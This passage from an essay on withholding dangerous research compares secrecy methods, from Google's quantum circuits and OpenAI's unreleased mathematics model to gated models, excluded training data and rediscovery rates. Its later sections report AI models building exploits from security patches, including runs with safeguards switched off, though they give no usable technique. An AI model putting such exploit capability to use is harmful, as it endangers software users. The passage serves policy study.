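Events in the next few months supported his point about attention. Gidney mentions that a contest to improve the circuits was being set up as a direct result of Google's paper. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open competition in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents tried to reduce the computing resources needed for the same addition. Each entry's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates, and a program checked that the circuit worked. Everyone could see and build on the best entries.

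By 26 July the competitors had reduced the score from 10.75 billion to about 1.5 billion, half of the 2.99 billion for Google's circuit. Long and colleagues warn that the two circuits solve slightly different versions of the problem, so they built a version closer to Google's, which still used fewer qubits and gates. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-authored both the paper that announced the withheld circuits and the one that presented better public circuits.

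Others improved only on Google's memory requirement. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) reduced the number of logical qubits to 835, but its circuit uses about 24 times as many Toffoli gates as the smaller of Google's circuits.

Google's approach achieved one of its aims by giving cryptocurrency owners a credible warning in March, before the circuits became public in June. But the secrecy could protect them only if it lasted until someone had a quantum computer large enough to run the attack, and it ended while no such machine existed.

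Other secrets of this kind may last longer. Google's rivals had an excellent hint in the earlier paper, and they could test their ideas on ordinary computers. A withheld method that depended on expensive experiments would be harder to reconstruct. Gidney was also speaking for himself. In March his colleagues Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, had urged other research teams to follow Google's example.

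### Mathematical results from an unreleased model

Google published a claim and withheld the result behind it, whereas OpenAI has published complete mathematical results while keeping the model that found them.

In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, found by an internal version of Astra that was not yet available to the public. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers subjects from sphere packing in high dimensions to the theory of quantum games. Alongside the manuscripts, OpenAI published the model's account of how it reached each solution and a Lean version of each proof.

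Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A mathematician who writes a proof on paper leaves out steps that readers can fill in, and may not notice that one of them is false. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the definitions and earlier steps. Authors can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry". Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's files contained none of these markers, so all ten formal proofs were complete.

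This gives outsiders a very strong check on whether the proofs are correct, without needing access to Astra or having to trust OpenAI. They still have to make sure that the statement in Lean matches the problem mathematicians wanted to solve, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Lean also can't show whether a proof is new or important, or whose ideas it uses.

Two of the ten results soon led to complaints about credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016. Miller accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising his work. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician at Cambridge, found that the main step in another proof combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. He thought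 that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the manuscript, but that the company had exaggerated in its publicity.

OpenAI claimed that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". It later changed this wording and told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. The mathematician Wood had made a similar complaint about an OpenAI result in May, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. She warned that AI tends to present every idea as its own.

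OpenAI argues that it would be misleading for a person to claim authorship of a proof that an AI system generated. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how much credit is due to the people whose ideas the system used. Readers can compare a published proof with earlier papers, as Miller and Fournier-Facio did, but while the model stays private, they can't investigate whether it learned an argument from one of those papers or worked it out independently.

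The developer Simon Willison (2026) also noticed that OpenAI had said what the ten solutions cost, but not how many other problems it had run Astra on without success. Ten successes out of twelve attempts would suggest a much more capable system than ten out of a thousand. Checking the proofs in Lean can't distinguish these cases, because the proofs are equally correct in both.

### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

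In September OpenAI claimed that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems, without naming the problems or publishing proofs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that some mathematicians objected to the lack of detail. OpenAI had disclosed only that the model worked, which attracted attention but left others unable to check the claim.

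An independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton then advised AI companies to publish their results promptly. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the group also wanted companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the amount of computing they had used.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 families of related results. This time it disclosed how many problems the model had been given, about 4,000. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. The company did not publish the prompts or the model's name, according to International Business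 Times.

These figures don't give a success rate, because OpenAI's staff chose the results they considered significant and one family can contain several proofs of the same thing. Outsiders also can't check the company's reported number of attempts or amount of computing, because they can't run the model themselves.

The larger release was harder to check than the August one. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42 percent of the main results had a proof in Lean. People will have to read the other proofs to check them, and Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) notes that checking a proof may take much longer than the model needed to produce it. The day after the release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. It keeps earlier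 versions public so readers can see what changed.

Some mathematicians also worry about who gets credit for being first when a private model produces hundreds of results. A researcher may have spent years on a problem and be close to a solution when the company publishes one. This concern grew after OpenAI claimed in September to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. One participant accused the company of misconduct over credit, which OpenAI disputes. The technology site TNW asked whether researchers can safely use an AI company's tools on unpublished work, and observed that they currently have to take the company's word for it.

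Releasing the results but keeping the model makes sense if the danger lies in a general speed-up of research, since a theorem about packing spheres doesn't enable anyone to produce the next 700 manuscripts. It works less well if one of the results is itself dangerous. The August release included a theorem about lattices, which underlie some newer ciphers, showing that a certain problem is hard. If the model had instead found a quick way to solve such a problem, OpenAI would have had to consider separately whether to publish that result.

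### Models for selected users

A company can also let only some outsiders use a model. *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026), a notice by the Georgetown University research centre CSET about a *TIME* article, names GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos as examples. It attributes the restrictions to worries about misuse in fields such as computer security and biology.

Anthropic published code that let anyone check the HAWK attack. But judging how dangerous Mythos Preview is depends more on how readily it would break another cryptographic scheme, and only the model's selected users could test that.

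IBBIS, an outside body, decides who may see the Paraphrase data, whereas a company that restricts its own model usually chooses the users itself. The company may have good security reasons for each choice, but if it leaves out its strongest critics, the people who can test its claims may be those least inclined to doubt them.

Restricted access is much easier to reverse than publishing a model for download, but people can bypass it through reselling and distillation, as they did with Anthropic's ordinary service. A short list of approved users would make both harder to do on a large scale, but one approved user's stolen password could still be enough to get a single dangerous question answered.

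### Data that models never learn from

Restricting access to a model means checking every user for as long as the model is in service. Its developers can avoid some of this work by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it well.

Evo 2's developers released the model, code and training data to everyone, but they left out of the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, animals and plants. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, known as phages, which is why the model could help to design phages. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that other developers have voluntarily left out data on viruses for similar reasons. Anyone who downloads Evo 2 can test how well the exclusion works, but other people can partly undo this kind of exclusion after a model's release.

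Excluding data on human viruses also makes a model less useful for designing vaccines and treatments. Developers have had to guess which data to exclude. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios that no expert-backed guidance explains which data pose a meaningful risk.

In February 2026 Pannu and other researchers proposed in *Science* that governments restrict some biological data at the source. More than 100 researchers endorsed the plan. It would leave most biological data open and restrict only a narrow set that makes misuse considerably easier, such as measurements that link a virus's genes to how well it spreads or escapes the immune system. Scientists with a legitimate purpose could still get the restricted data, but not anonymously. Governments would review the restrictions regularly as the science changed.

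This would protect against both careless and malicious developers, since neither could train a model on data they did not have. It would work best for unpublished data, because information already on the internet, including many measurements of well-known viruses, can't be recalled. Jaime Yassif of NTI therefore recommends concentrating on the very large datasets that scientists will produce in the coming years to train stronger models.

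She also asks how narrow the protected band can be, which the proposal can't answer in advance. If a model can learn what makes a human virus contagious from data on animal viruses, or from biology in general, restricting only the human data will achieve little, but if governments restrict all of it, they will slow down a large part of biology. Researchers could help settle this by training models with and without particular kinds of data and comparing what they can do, though the results might themselves need protection.

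An outbreak would be the hardest test of data access controls. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Researchers around the world began designing tests and vaccines as soon as Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, without first having to prove who they were. Access controls would need a way to release data within hours in an emergency, and someone with the authority to use it.

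### The methods compared

Groups can combine these methods, for instance by leaving dangerous data out of a model and then offering it only to selected users.

| Method and example | What the group releases | What it withholds | Who can check the claim | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered access: the Paraphrase Project | The main findings, after DNA companies had improved their screening | Sensitive data and code | Scientists whom IBBIS approves | The committee can misjudge an applicant, and it can't undo a leak |
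| Zero-knowledge proof: Google's circuits | The cost of the attack, with a proof | The circuits | Anyone, if the testing software is sound | It suits only claims that a computer can test, and the announcement encourages others to find the secret |
| Results without the tool: OpenAI's mathematics | Manuscripts, many Lean proofs and some summaries of reasoning | The model and the prompts | Anyone can check the proofs, but not the claims about the model | Readers can't trace where the model got its ideas, and a result may be dangerous in itself |
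| Selected users: Mythos Preview and GPT-Rosalind | Use of the model for a few | The trained model, and access for everyone else | The selected users | Users can pass on access or train another model on the answers |
| Data left out of training: Evo 2 | The model, code and remaining data | No file, but the model lacks some knowledge | Anyone who downloads the model | Other people can partly undo the exclusion, and defenders lose a useful tool |
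| Restricted data: the *Science* proposal | Most biological data | A narrow band of data on dangerous viruses | Approved scientists | Much of the older data is already public, and checks could delay work in an outbreak |

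## How long withholding delays other people

Withholding a result delays other people but can't stop them from finding it themselves. Schrottenloher published circuits about as good as Google's two months after Google announced its own. A group considering withholding a result needs to estimate how long the delay would be and what anyone could do in that time.

### A simple model of rediscovery

Suppose *n* other groups could reach the result, each working independently with the same constant success rate of *r* per year. Their rates add up to *n* × *r*, so the expected time until the first group succeeds is 1/(*n* × *r*) years. This formula is standard in probability theory, but its application to withheld research is the author's own and doesn't come from published work, nor do the examples and conclusions that follow from it.

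With five groups and a rate of 0.2 a year for each, the expected lead is 1/(5 × 0.2), or one year. The chance that the secret lasts *t* years is e^(−*nrt*), where *n* is the number of groups and *r* is the yearly rate for each. In this example, the secret has a 37 percent chance of lasting a full year and about an even chance of ending within eight months.

Other groups learn from an announcement that the result is possible and worth looking for. If this triples each group's rate to 0.6, the expected lead falls to 1/(5 × 0.6) years, or four months, and the chance that the secret lasts a year falls to 5 percent. An announcement can also increase *n*, as Google's did by prompting an open contest to improve the circuits.

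It is hard to estimate how many rivals a group has and how close they are to the same result. In February 1939 Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he thought every nuclear physics laboratory was studying how uranium atoms split. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), found that only their two groups were then doing the difficult and crucial experiment of detecting the neutrons that a splitting atom releases. Both groups succeeded by the middle of March. Fermi had greatly overestimated the number of rivals, but Joliot's group was so close that secrecy at Columbia alone would have hardly delayed the discovery.

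A group may also be unsure about the rate. Suppose it thinks that its five rivals all have the same rate, which is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35. The average is still 0.2, but the expected lead is four years if the rate is 0.05 and about seven months if it is 0.35. Anyone who needs the time to prepare a defence should plan for seven months.

### When the length of the delay matters

If publication would bring benefits worth *B* a year and cause harm worth *H* a year, both at constant rates, a delay of *T* years avoids *HT* of harm and loses *BT* of benefit, for a net gain of (*H* − *B*)*T*. A longer delay increases the size of the gain or loss but can't turn one into the other. If the benefits exceed the harm, withholding for two years loses twice as much as withholding for one.

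A group therefore can't justify secrecy just by showing that its secret would last. It may still have a good case for secrecy if someone else would find the result within months, because a short delay also does little harm.

The length does matter when defenders can use the time to finish a defence. Suppose the group tells them privately, and they need six months to build something that removes the harm. With the same five rival groups, the three choices compare as follows:

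| Choice | Expected lead | Chance that the secret lasts six months | Expected time without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | None | None | 6 months |
| Announce the result but withhold it | 4 months | 22% | 2.9 months |
| Withhold it and announce nothing | 12 months | 61% | 1.3 months |

Once the defence is ready, the group should publish, because further secrecy loses benefits without preventing any harm. The Paraphrase team did roughly this when it waited for DNA companies to improve their screening. A group withholding a general method has no such date to wait for, because nobody can build defences against discoveries that haven't been made.

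According to Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security suggested a similar test in 2018. He thought researchers might suppress a harmful finding that was hard to discover but easy to reproduce. In the model's terms, *r* is small and the lead is long because the finding is hard to discover. *H* is large because many people could reproduce the finding and use it as soon as it came out. Other experts suggested waiting to publish a finding until a countermeasure was ready to be published with it.

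In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues add that a group can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one. This favours withholding a result for a while when the group is very unsure how dangerous it is. It also favours caution about announcements, which are just as hard to take back.

### Fermi's graphite measurement

Fermi later withheld a result himself, and historians disagree about what difference this made. He wanted to build a nuclear reactor, which needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. For ordinary uranium, the main choices were heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. Graphite would work only if carbon absorbed very few neutrons. A good moderator has a small absorption cross section, which measures how readily its atoms absorb neutrons and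 is given here in thousandths of a unit called the barn.

In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption cross section at 3.0 millibarns, small enough for graphite to be a promising moderator for a chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had been campaigning for secrecy since before the war, asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, but he kept the figure secret after George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually asked him to.

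The following January, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested graphite made by Siemens and calculated a cross section of 7.5 millibarns for pure carbon. A colleague had worked out that no reactor could run above 7.8, so this left almost no margin. Bothe advised against graphite, and German physicists concentrated on heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart therefore thought that publishing Fermi's figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. It could also have redirected research in Britain and the Soviet Union, where scientists had likewise paid little attention to carbon.

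In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reject the idea that a German measuring error decided the matter. They recalculated the wartime results with modern data and found that both sides had used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which threw their measurements off by about 20 percent. Fermi's 3.0 was close to the modern figure of about 3.2, but almost certainly only because his errors cancelled the effect of impurities. When American physicists repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

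Bothe's graphite really was unsuitable. It contained much more boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, than any graphite Fermi considered. Its corrected cross section was 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the purest graphite in the first American reactor. The Americans owed most of this advantage to an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, which they found only in the winter of 1941–42. Before that, they too had seriously considered other moderators.

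The German army knew by February 1942 that its sample had contained boron, but it believed that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Steelmakers were also desperately short of coke, and the army wanted only research that would affect the war soon. Park and colleagues conclude that giving up graphite was a reasonable decision.

Their evidence considerably weakens Weart's claim about Germany. Werner Heisenberg had predicted a cross section of 3 millibarns in 1939, so Fermi's result would have confirmed a number the Germans already had. It might have convinced them a year or two earlier that impurities were the problem, but they would still have needed a source of pure graphite. The shortage of German coke does not affect Weart's point about Britain and the Soviet Union, which could have looked for materials elsewhere.

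The figure stayed secret for years. As late as 1944 Bothe published a value of 6.4 millibarns for pure carbon. The delay may still have made little difference to Germany, because its lack of material was a greater obstacle than not knowing the figure.

Other nuclear secrets did not last as long. According to Weart, scientists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union worked out between June 1939 and February 1940 that a reactor was possible with a suitable moderator. None of them published this, so each group could have believed it alone knew. Szilard withheld his paper on reactors in February 1940, two months after Heisenberg told the German army that fission could produce energy on a large scale.

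In late May 1940, Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself split. The element was plutonium, which the United States later used in the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. On 15 June, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley published the essential first step of the same process. They hadn't noticed its connection to fission, so they had no reason to withhold it.

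### Secret software flaws

The best statistics on how long secrets last come from software. Hackers and intelligence agencies stockpile zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's maker doesn't know about. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, examined one group's private collection from 2002 to 2016.

The flaws stayed useful for 6.9 years on average. According to The Intercept (2017), a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or more. Severe flaws were no more likely to be fixed quickly than minor ones. If flaws were discovered at a constant rate and lasted 6.9 years on average, a quarter would be found within two years and a quarter would last more than nine and a half, which is fairly close to these figures.

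Other people found the flaws slowly. CyberScoop reports that they had found 0.87 percent after 90 days, 5.7 percent after a year and 40 percent after 14 years. These figures fit the model less well, because a constant rate of 5.7 percent a year would give 1.4 percent after 90 days and 56 percent after 14 years. Herr and Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, warn that the rate can change significantly with the interval chosen. Some flaws are probably also much harder to find than others, so those not found in the early years would remain undiscovered for longer than the average suggests.

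The RAND figures may be too low. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's collection of flaws is small and perhaps unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws became public. An intelligence agency that found the same flaw would keep quiet about it, so its discovery would not appear in the data. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes a lower estimate from Brown, of the security company Exodus, who said flaws lasted about a year on average and three years at most. He knew the trade well, but he was relying on personal experience.

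All of these figures also come from a time when people did most of the searching for flaws, so neither the RAND rates nor Brown's estimate is a reliable guide to how long a flaw will stay secret now.

### GPT-2 and the lag of open models

The delay was much shorter for GPT-2. OpenAI published the method and a small version of the model when it announced GPT-2, so the two Brown University students could copy the largest version without a new idea, though they still needed data and computing power. They released their copy six months after the announcement, in August 2019, and OpenAI released the original in November.

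Wasil and colleagues think the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, led others to build similar models sooner, partly through publicity and partly by revealing technical insights and encouraging open-source tools. The example doesn't isolate the effect of an announcement alone, so the tripling of *r* in the model above is only an assumption.

For current AI models, the closest available measure of this delay is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones, which companies keep on their own machines. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated an average lag of three months, using an index that combines many tests of ability. For the period since January 2026, it estimates four months, which corresponds to a gap in ability about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

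The lag seems to be somewhat longer for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on individual tasks and simulated networks and found that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months.

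The delay varies widely around these averages. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that no open model matched GPT-4 until Meta's Llama-3-405B, more than a year later. DeepSeek-R1 came only four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, though it didn't fully catch up.

The measurements also cover only how long open models took to match past closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on a different index in June. The best open model scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. A lag of 3.4 months therefore doesn't mean that open developers will match today's best model in 3.4 months.

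The lag also doesn't measure how long a particular method stays secret. Open developers may catch up by inventing a different method or by training on a closed model's answers, and they may fall behind because they lack computing power, even when they know the method. For someone worried about misuse, though, whether a dangerous ability is available matters more than how its developers achieved it.

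AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare using the strongest closed models, before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Four to seven months may not be enough, because open-source maintainers are already patching flaws much more slowly than Anthropic reports them.

### What the known cases leave out

The cases differ widely in what outsiders had to work from:

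| What people withheld | What they made public | Time until others had it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon's neutron cross section, 1940 | Nothing | German physicists still had a much higher figure in 1944 |
| The route to plutonium, 1940 | Nothing | Others published the first step in less than a month |
| A private collection of software flaws, 2002–2016 | Nothing | 5.7% found by others after a year and 40% after 14 years |
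| The largest GPT-2 model, 2019 | The method, results and a small model | Six months |
| GPT-4's method and trained model, 2023 | Test results and use of the model | More than a year for an open model of similar ability |
| o1-preview's method and trained model, 2024 | Test results and use of the model | Four months for an open model that came close |
| Google's circuits, 2026 | Their cost, with a proof | Two months |
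| The best closed models for hacking, 2026 | Test results and use of some models | Four to seven months for open models of similar ability |

Several of these secrets, including AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of biological molecules, ended within months, but that doesn't mean most secrets do. Outsiders usually learn of a withheld AI method when its owner announces it or somebody else finds it, so the table can't include methods that a company never mentioned and nobody rediscovered.

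The resulting error can be large. Suppose 100 groups each keep one secret, and each year others discover 5.7 percent of the remaining secrets. After one year, about six secrets will be out, having lasted about six months on average. Someone who studied only those six would think that secrets last six months, but at that rate the average is 17 years.

The RAND study largely avoids this problem because Ablon and Bogart began with a list of secrets, including some that nobody else had found. Nobody has published a similar list for AI methods. Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI companies store each withheld finding, with its date, in a private repository. If companies later disclosed how many of those findings others had reached, and when, researchers could estimate rediscovery rates directly.

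The table also can't show how much announcements shorten a lead. The secrets that lasted longest were unannounced, as the model predicts. But the announced results are mostly from recent computer science, where a rival can test an idea without building a facility such as a reactor, so they would probably have been easier to reproduce even without an announcement.

### Whether AI research tools shorten the delay

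AI tools could shorten the lead by speeding up each group's work and letting more groups attempt it. If they doubled both *n* and *r* in the earlier example, the expected lead would fall from twelve months to three.

The clearest evidence comes from security patches. A patch partly discloses the flaw it repairs, because an attacker can study what the programmers changed. Working out an attack from a patch used to require scarce experts. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had built eight working attacks by itself from 18 recent patches for the Firefox browser. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Each Windows attack gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

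The researchers used flaws that became public after the models' training data ended, so that data could not have contained the answers. The first Windows attack took 31 minutes and the slowest about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Anthropic's publicly available models also built attacks when the company switched off their safeguards, but they built fewer.

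Less than five months later, Epoch AI reported similar results from GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. The model built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. Restricting Mythos Preview to selected users could therefore delay this kind of attack only briefly.

AI may also be making independent discovery more common, as Project Zero and Anthropic argued when they shortened their deadlines. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand thinks someone who reports a flaw can no longer assume nobody else has found it. The RAND figure of 0.87 percent after 90 days supported that assumption, but nobody has repeated the study since AI models began searching for flaws on a large scale.

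The patch tests are weaker evidence about how quickly rivals could reproduce a scientific method. A patch reveals far more than an announcement that a method works, and a computer can check an attack in seconds. Even with those advantages, Mythos Preview failed to build a complete attack from more than half of the patches. With a biological method, rivals may have to wait weeks for each experiment, even if an AI system suggests the next one quickly.

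The lag of open models shows no clear trend either. AISI found that it had shrunk for hacking, while Epoch AI's average lag for general ability rose from three months to four. The two organisations use different tests, and the changes are small.

A laboratory could estimate how long its own secret would delay others. Before announcing a result, it could give AI agents the draft announcement and the published literature, and see whether they can work out what it is withholding. If they succeed within days, the laboratory should expect a short lead. If they fail, it learns much less, because rivals may know something the agents don't and may have better models within a few months.

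## Why companies have little commercial reason to publish

A four-month lead over other groups gives defenders little time, but it can be worth a great deal to a company. The first firm with a better discovery method can patent what it finds and sign up customers before its rivals catch up. Many companies would therefore keep such a method secret even if nobody could misuse it.

### Who pays for a method and who gains from it

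Economists described the underlying problem long before AI companies existed. In 1959 Richard Nelson pointed out that the results of basic research are often most useful to someone other than the firm that paid for it, so a firm that considers only its own profit will do less of it than would be best for society. Nelson expected firms with many products to do more basic research, because they have more ways to use an unexpected result. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow added that information is cheap to copy and hard to sell. Buyers can't judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

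Suppose a firm spends $5 million on a method for finding battery materials. If it keeps the method secret, it earns $12 million from the materials, a profit of $7 million. If it publishes, rivals use the method too and the firm earns only $4 million, a loss of $1 million, but everyone else gains $40 million. Publication is far better for society as a whole, but a firm that knew it would have to publish might never have developed the method. Celera's genome data raised the same difficulty.

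Arrow's point about selling information also helps explain why AI companies sell access to a system but keep its method secret. A customer can try a model that runs on the company's machines and judge its answers without learning how it works. The company gets paid, and rivals learn only what they can work out from the answers.

In 2021 the economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer measured how much the fear of helping rivals affects corporate research. They looked for patents that cited any of about 800,000 scientific papers published by American companies between 1980 and 2015. They took citations in a company's own patents as a sign that it was using its research, and counted citations in rivals' patents as spillovers, or benefits to companies that had not paid for the research. Companies produced more research when their own inventors used it, and less when rivals did.

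This is good evidence that spillovers matter to companies, but it doesn't show how often they choose secrecy. A company that publishes fewer papers may be doing less research, or doing the same amount and hiding more of it. Patent citations also miss rivals who copy a training technique without filing a patent. The data end before the current race to build general AI models, in which a single technique can improve every product a competitor sells.

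### What a company gains by publishing

Companies still publish partly because scientists want them to. In a 2004 study, the economist Scott Stern asked biologists about all their job offers, including those they had turned down. He compared offers made to the same person because the most able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which can hide the trade-off between the two when different scientists are compared. Firms that allowed their researchers to publish tended to offer less money than other firms offered the same scientist. A firm that forbids publication therefore has to pay more or accept that some candidates will go elsewhere.

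Publication also persuades customers that a product works. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's earlier program for predicting the shapes of proteins, became popular partly because hundreds of academic groups had verified it, according to *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*, an opinion article in Undark by Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student who works on protein engineering. Google's chief executive has said that more than 1.8 million people have used versions of AlphaFold. But customers mostly need to know that a product works, and a company can show them this without publishing the method, by publishing test results or letting them try the product.

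A third reason is that patents require disclosure but protect AI training methods poorly, because a competitor can use a patented method on its own machines without anyone outside finding out. Drugs are easier to protect because a competitor has to sell the molecule openly, so the patent owner can sue. A company that has both can patent the drugs and keep the software secret.

Some companies also publish to stop a rival from patenting the same idea, or because they sell something else that becomes more valuable when the idea spreads. A chip maker, for instance, gains if a published method leads more people to buy chips. A company whose main product is the discovery system itself does not gain in this way.

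### DeepMind's reported delays

Google DeepMind, once one of the most open corporate laboratories, seems to have become less willing to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had made its approval process stricter and placed a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that managers considered strategic. One researcher could not imagine the company today publishing the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which Google researchers described in 2017. OpenAI built its GPT models on that design, in what may be the most expensive spillover in the industry's history, at least for Google.

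A former researcher told the newspaper that being unable to publish can end a scientific career. Stern's results would predict this kind of pressure, but a large AI company can afford to relieve it by paying researchers more.

The report also included one employee's accusation that DeepMind had stopped the publication of research showing its Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than competitors' models. These accounts came from unnamed staff, and the newspaper could not show how common such cases were. If the accusation is true, a process meant to protect trade secrets also withheld information the public needed to judge a model's safety.

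### When caution and profit agree

In March 2023, OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that withheld the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power, the training data and the training method. It cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but did not say which details were dangerous and which were only commercially valuable. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge the same week that competition was the more important reason at the time, and that he expected safety to become more important later.

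Both reasons can be sincere, but they favor the same decision, so outsiders can't tell from the decision how seriously the company takes either one. A company that publishes a method gains recruits and credibility but loses some of its advantage over rivals. It will publish only if the gain exceeds that loss plus the weight it gives to possible harm. If the loss alone exceeds the gain, the company will stay silent even if it gives no weight to harm.

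A mistake about *h* therefore has no consequences inside the company. If its safety team rates a harmless method as dangerous, the company makes the decision it would have made anyway, and nobody there has a reason to check the estimate. In a university, the same mistake stops somebody from publishing a paper. The student who needs that paper to get a job will ask for the evidence, and so may the supervisor and the funder. These people have their own interests and may underestimate the danger, but someone does challenge the estimate.

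When a company withholds a discovery method, outsiders learn little about whether the method is dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one method in ten is seriously dangerous. University groups withhold 90 percent of the dangerous methods and, out of excessive caution, 5 percent of the harmless ones. A method withheld by a university group then has about a 67 percent chance of being dangerous (0.09 ÷ 0.135). Companies withhold 95 percent of the dangerous methods and 80 percent of the harmless ones. A method withheld by a company therefore has about a 12 percent chance of being dangerous (0.095 ÷ 0.815), hardly more than the 10 percent an outsider would have assumed before learning that it was withheld.

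The incentive reverses when the company decides whether to sell access to a system, because a high estimate of the danger would cost it money. The same company may therefore exaggerate the danger of a paper and play down the danger of a product based on the same research. A company can consistently judge the paper dangerous and the product safe, since it can refuse a customer's request, while the paper might help a rival that has no safeguards. But a company that withholds a method because of its danger should be able to explain why selling access to a system that uses it is safe.

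### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 is the best-documented case of a company withholding a discovery system and then partly relenting. Like AlphaFold 2, it predicts the structures of proteins, but also how they interact with DNA, RNA and potential drugs. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, its London spin-off, which uses it to look for medicines.

*Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code or the trained model, although its own policy requires authors to make code promptly available. Readers got pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps that a computer can't run. They could also use a free website, but it was "capped at ten predictions per day", according to a letter of protest quoted in Seadle's *Should AI code be available for reviewers?* The paper's reviewers didn't get the code either. One of them, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, asked for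 it repeatedly, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024).

Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, told *Nature* that the company had to balance access for scientists against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery".

Ten scientists, including Dunbrack, submitted the letter to *Nature* on 14 May. They thought the paper disclosed about enough for an announcement on a company website, but far too little for a scientific publication. They also complained that the cap on predictions kept others from verifying the paper's broad claims or using the model on a large scale. More than 1,000 people had signed by the end of the month. Kohli soon promised on social media that academics would be able to download the model within six months.

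*Nature* defended itself in a 22 May editorial, arguing that publishing peer-reviewed work from private companies promotes the sharing of knowledge and that its editors may decide whether authors have to release all of their code. Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief, also appeared to suggest to reporters that biosecurity and ethical concerns had justified publishing without the code. But Undark noted that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as a reason. The closest statement Johnson could find was a sentence in the press release about consulting 50 experts on the capabilities and possible risks of successive AlphaFold models.

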